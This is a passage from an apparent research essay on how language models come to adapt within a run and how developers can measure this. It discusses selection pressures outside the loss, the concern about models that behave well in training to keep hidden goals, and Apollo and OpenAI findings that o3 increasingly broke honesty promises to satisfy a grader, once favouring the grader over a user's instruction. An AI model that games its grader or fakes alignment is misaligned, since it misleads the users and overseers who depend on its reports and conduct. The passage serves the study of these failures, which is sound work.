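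Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Diversity thresholds and embedding resets offer some control in small models, but developers of large models mostly have to measure in-context learning during training.

A company that builds on someone else's model may be able to control only what stays in the context. Clearing the context removes what the model has learned during a run, whereas knowledge stored in weights is much harder to remove. However, the model can learn the same things again, and an agent that keeps notes in files will still have them after the reset unless someone clears those too.

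### An incentive outside the loss

The levers in the table don't include how developers choose among trained models, a part of training that can matter a great deal. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can influence their own future inputs. Its motivating example is a news recommender that predicts what people will click. The recommender can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. Its designers want only the first kind of improvement, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

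In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the reward at the current step by 0.5 but reduces it at the next step by 1. The learners used a discount factor of zero, so they should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

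Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It still ranked learners by a single reward, the one from the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Shorter intervals also encouraged cooperation, because the outer loop selected more often.

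A small calculation shows how the two loops pull in opposite directions. If a learner cooperates with probability c at every step, its expected reward per step is

$$c-\frac{c}{2}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{c-1}{2}.$$

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the penalty for cooperating now. The inner loop treats the previous action as fixed, so only the penalty affects its update, which pushes c down. The outer loop compares total rewards and copies the learner with the higher c, because a learner with c = 0.9 averages −0.05 and one with c = 0.1 averages −0.45.

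In one further experiment, the outer loop was itself a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised the reward summed over an interval. Cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step, which supports the explanation that the outer loop produces cooperation by optimising reward over a longer period. But in another experiment, Q-learning agents with a discount of zero and no outer loop also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, most of its cooperative steps followed cooperation and most of its defections followed defection, which made cooperating look better than it was. Setting the discount to zero therefore does not reliably remove long-run incentives, as the results for bandit agents that kept exploring had also suggested.

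The same problem appeared in a prediction task with no rewards. The learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners trained the ordinary way kept predicting zero, while population-based training often led learners to accept a larger error now for a smaller one later.

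Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares learners. Swapping reduced cooperation and dishonest predictions to nearly their levels under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached up to 20%.

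In a simulated news service, however, swapping did not work well. Users became more interested in topics they were shown, and those who liked the recommendations used the service more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Some of that change could accompany better recommendations, so it is fairer to compare recommenders at equal accuracy. In that comparison, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy exceeded 60%. The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would affect users, so the experiment measures how much the outer loop strengthens this effect and does not estimate it for real services.

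None of these learners had to adapt within a run. In the dilemma, the policy was a single probability of defecting, with no memory. But the experiments show that the written loss can leave out some of what training rewards. A developer might train a model only on isolated attempts, then keep whichever saved version does best on its third attempt at new problems. That choice rewards improvement across attempts, even though the loss does not include it. Deciding whether an ability is emergent therefore requires looking at the whole procedure, including how the developers chose the settings and the final version.

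This kind of selection also continues after training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a customer who assigns the next job to the copy of a model that completed the last one. If the copies have the same weights but different memories, the customer is in effect selecting among memories.

### Does an adapting network have its own goal?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a network with a different goal from the one its designers intended. Training selects networks by their behaviour. When tasks are varied and difficult, a network that searches for good plans may do better than one with a fixed set of responses, so training may favour search. The search needs an internal criterion for which plans are good, and many criteria can produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. The trained network may end up with a criterion that is easier to represent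 than the intended goal, and the difference would become visible only in new situations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simple agent that illustrates the last step. Training rewarded the agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. The two are equivalent as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, so training can leave the goal ambiguous, though running to the right doesn't require any search.

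Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about a network that understands it is in training and behaves well only to stop training from changing its goal. They argue that this would require a goal that extends beyond the next weight update. RL² assigns credit across episodes but not across weight updates, because all the episodes of a trial take place between updates. This credit could still encourage a network to care about later episodes, and nobody knows how such a preference would generalise.

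The main reply is that a system can adapt to its history without having a separate goal. A bandit player can adapt just by comparing two tallies, with no hidden preference that could conflict with earning coins. A network's improvement during a run is therefore very weak evidence that it has a goal of its own.

If a network reads rewards from its context, changing those rewards can test whether its goal comes from them or is stored in its weights, because only a stored goal should persist when different behaviour is rewarded. The XLand agent is harder to classify because it could recognise success without seeing a reward. But it received its goal as an input, and nobody showed that it searched through plans to reach it.

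The reply does not rule out separate goals. A network with a separate goal could use the same ability to adapt to pursue it more effectively in unfamiliar surroundings. Brown and Young (2026) report in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training distribution, and that there is no principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behavior in those conditions. To begin developing one, they studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

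### Why general strategies spread

One way to make such predictions is to treat a network's habits as traits that become more or less common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait s is

$$\Delta\bar{s}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}},$$

where w is how strongly selection favours each response and the bar denotes an average. Suppose a model checks its earlier mistakes in 20% of its answers. Those answers earn 0.6 on average and the others 0.5. If an update reweights answers in proportion to their reward, the share with checking rises from 20% to 23.1%, although the reward has no term for checking.

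*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests this idea on a tabular policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Reward depended on an action's hidden quality. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, even though the reward function ignored them all. Emergent adaptation could grow in the same way whenever it correlates with higher reward. In a table, though, each prompt has its own action probabilities, so learning on one prompt cannot carry over to another.

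Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

When computation is fixed, training on more environments slows the learning of tricks specific to each one, but not the learning of a strategy that transfers perfectly between them. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 practice runs. With ten environments, the model gets 1,000 runs to learn the tricks of each one, but with a thousand environments it gets only ten. In both cases, all 10,000 runs help it learn the transferable strategy.

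*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model on LessWrong, shows why a general strategy might nevertheless fail to spread. It divides runs into those in which the model reasons about its reward, a share p that earn S on average, and those in which it relies on skills specific to the environment, which earn L. The expected reward is pS + (1 − p)L. Under the model's assumptions, the log odds of reward-seeking grow in proportion to

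$$p(1-p)(S-L).$$

With an advantage S − L of 0.3, reward-seeking initially grows at a rate of 0.075 when half of the runs involve it, but only 0.0003 when one in a thousand does. Growth is then about 250 times slower, so the local skills may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. If reward-seeking transfers between environments and local skills hardly do, adding environments speeds up its growth. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to outcompete local skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every run is either reward-seeking or not.

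In-context learning also works across environments, so by the same reasoning, varied training should favour it over memorised answers. This agrees with the experiments on task diversity. But neither the framework nor the toy model predicts which general strategy a model will learn. A model can do well in many environments by working out either what each task requires or what the grader checks. Developers who add variety to encourage the first ability may also strengthen the second.

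### Learning to follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this effect in a real training run. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

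They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
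|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also increasingly followed these preferences in harmless matters such as quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's preference between them changed much less over training.

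These results show that a disposition grew during reinforcement learning, but not that the models adapted within a run, because the researchers changed the models' beliefs by changing their weights. A model with this disposition can, however, adapt by acting on any clue about grading that appears in its context. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a version from late in training for an odd number, but the prompt also contained information about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number. A model that is good at learning from context could presumably also infer a grading rule from the scores of its earlier attempts.

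More varied training would not necessarily help. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward in any environment, so training does not penalise it for doing so.

It is unclear how general the finding is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, the failed replication doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always make a model seek reward.

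### Testing a given model

A developer can't tell from the training objective or the theory what a particular model will do, so they have to measure it. Suppose the developer has 500 tasks, each with something hidden that the model can discover on one attempt and use on the next. The developer keeps the weights fixed and, between attempts, resets everything outside the model's context, including files. Without the reset, later attempts might be easier only because the model had changed its environment, as the learners in the prisoner's dilemma did.

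The basic way to measure adaptation is to plot the success rate at each attempt, running every task for the full number of attempts even after a success. A flat line shows no improvement, but the tasks may have been too easy or too hard to reveal any. A rising line can come from learning or from repeating an answer that already worked, so the developer should look separately at tasks the model failed on the first attempt. The developer can also vary how many attempts the model expects. If the model does worse on the first attempt but better on later ones when it expects more attempts, it is probably giving up early reward to gain information.

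Suppose the model solves 200 of 500 tasks on its first attempt and 90 of the remaining 300 (30%) on its second. For comparison, the same model should retry those 300 with an empty context. If it then solves 36 (12%), the record of the first attempt accounts for the difference of 18 percentage points, which is more than five times the standard error. If it again solves about 90, retrying alone explains the improvement.

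If a developer wipes the model's memory partway through a run, success on the unsolved tasks should fall to the level of independent retries and then start to climb again. If success doesn't fall, the model either isn't using its memory or has kept the information somewhere the wipe missed. The developer can also replace the memory with one of similar length from a different task. If the replacement helps as much as the original, the model has probably picked up the format or some general hints and learned little about the particular task.

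A developer can test whether a model uses rewards by shuffling or reversing the scores while keeping the record of attempts the same. If success drops, the model uses the scores. If success doesn't change, the model may be ignoring them, or the attempts themselves may contain enough information, so this test works best on tasks like bandits, where the rewards are the only clue. If the model follows altered scores against the user's clear instructions, it is prioritizing the grader over the user. A capable model may also notice that something is odd. Højmark and colleagues show that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, which is one reason they changed beliefs through fine-tuning instead of the prompt.

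Finally, the developer should repeat these tests on tasks that differ more and more from the training tasks, starting with new mazes of a familiar kind, then mazes with different regularities, then games with newly invented rules. If the model stops improving across attempts at the second stage, it was relying on regularities of its training tasks. If it still improves under newly invented rules, it has a more general way of learning. For commercial models, whose training tasks outsiders don't know, randomly generated rules are the safest choice. When a model fails at a new game, the developer should also tell it the rules and let it try again. If it still fails, it lacks a skill that the game requires, and the first failure is not evidence about its ability to learn the rules.
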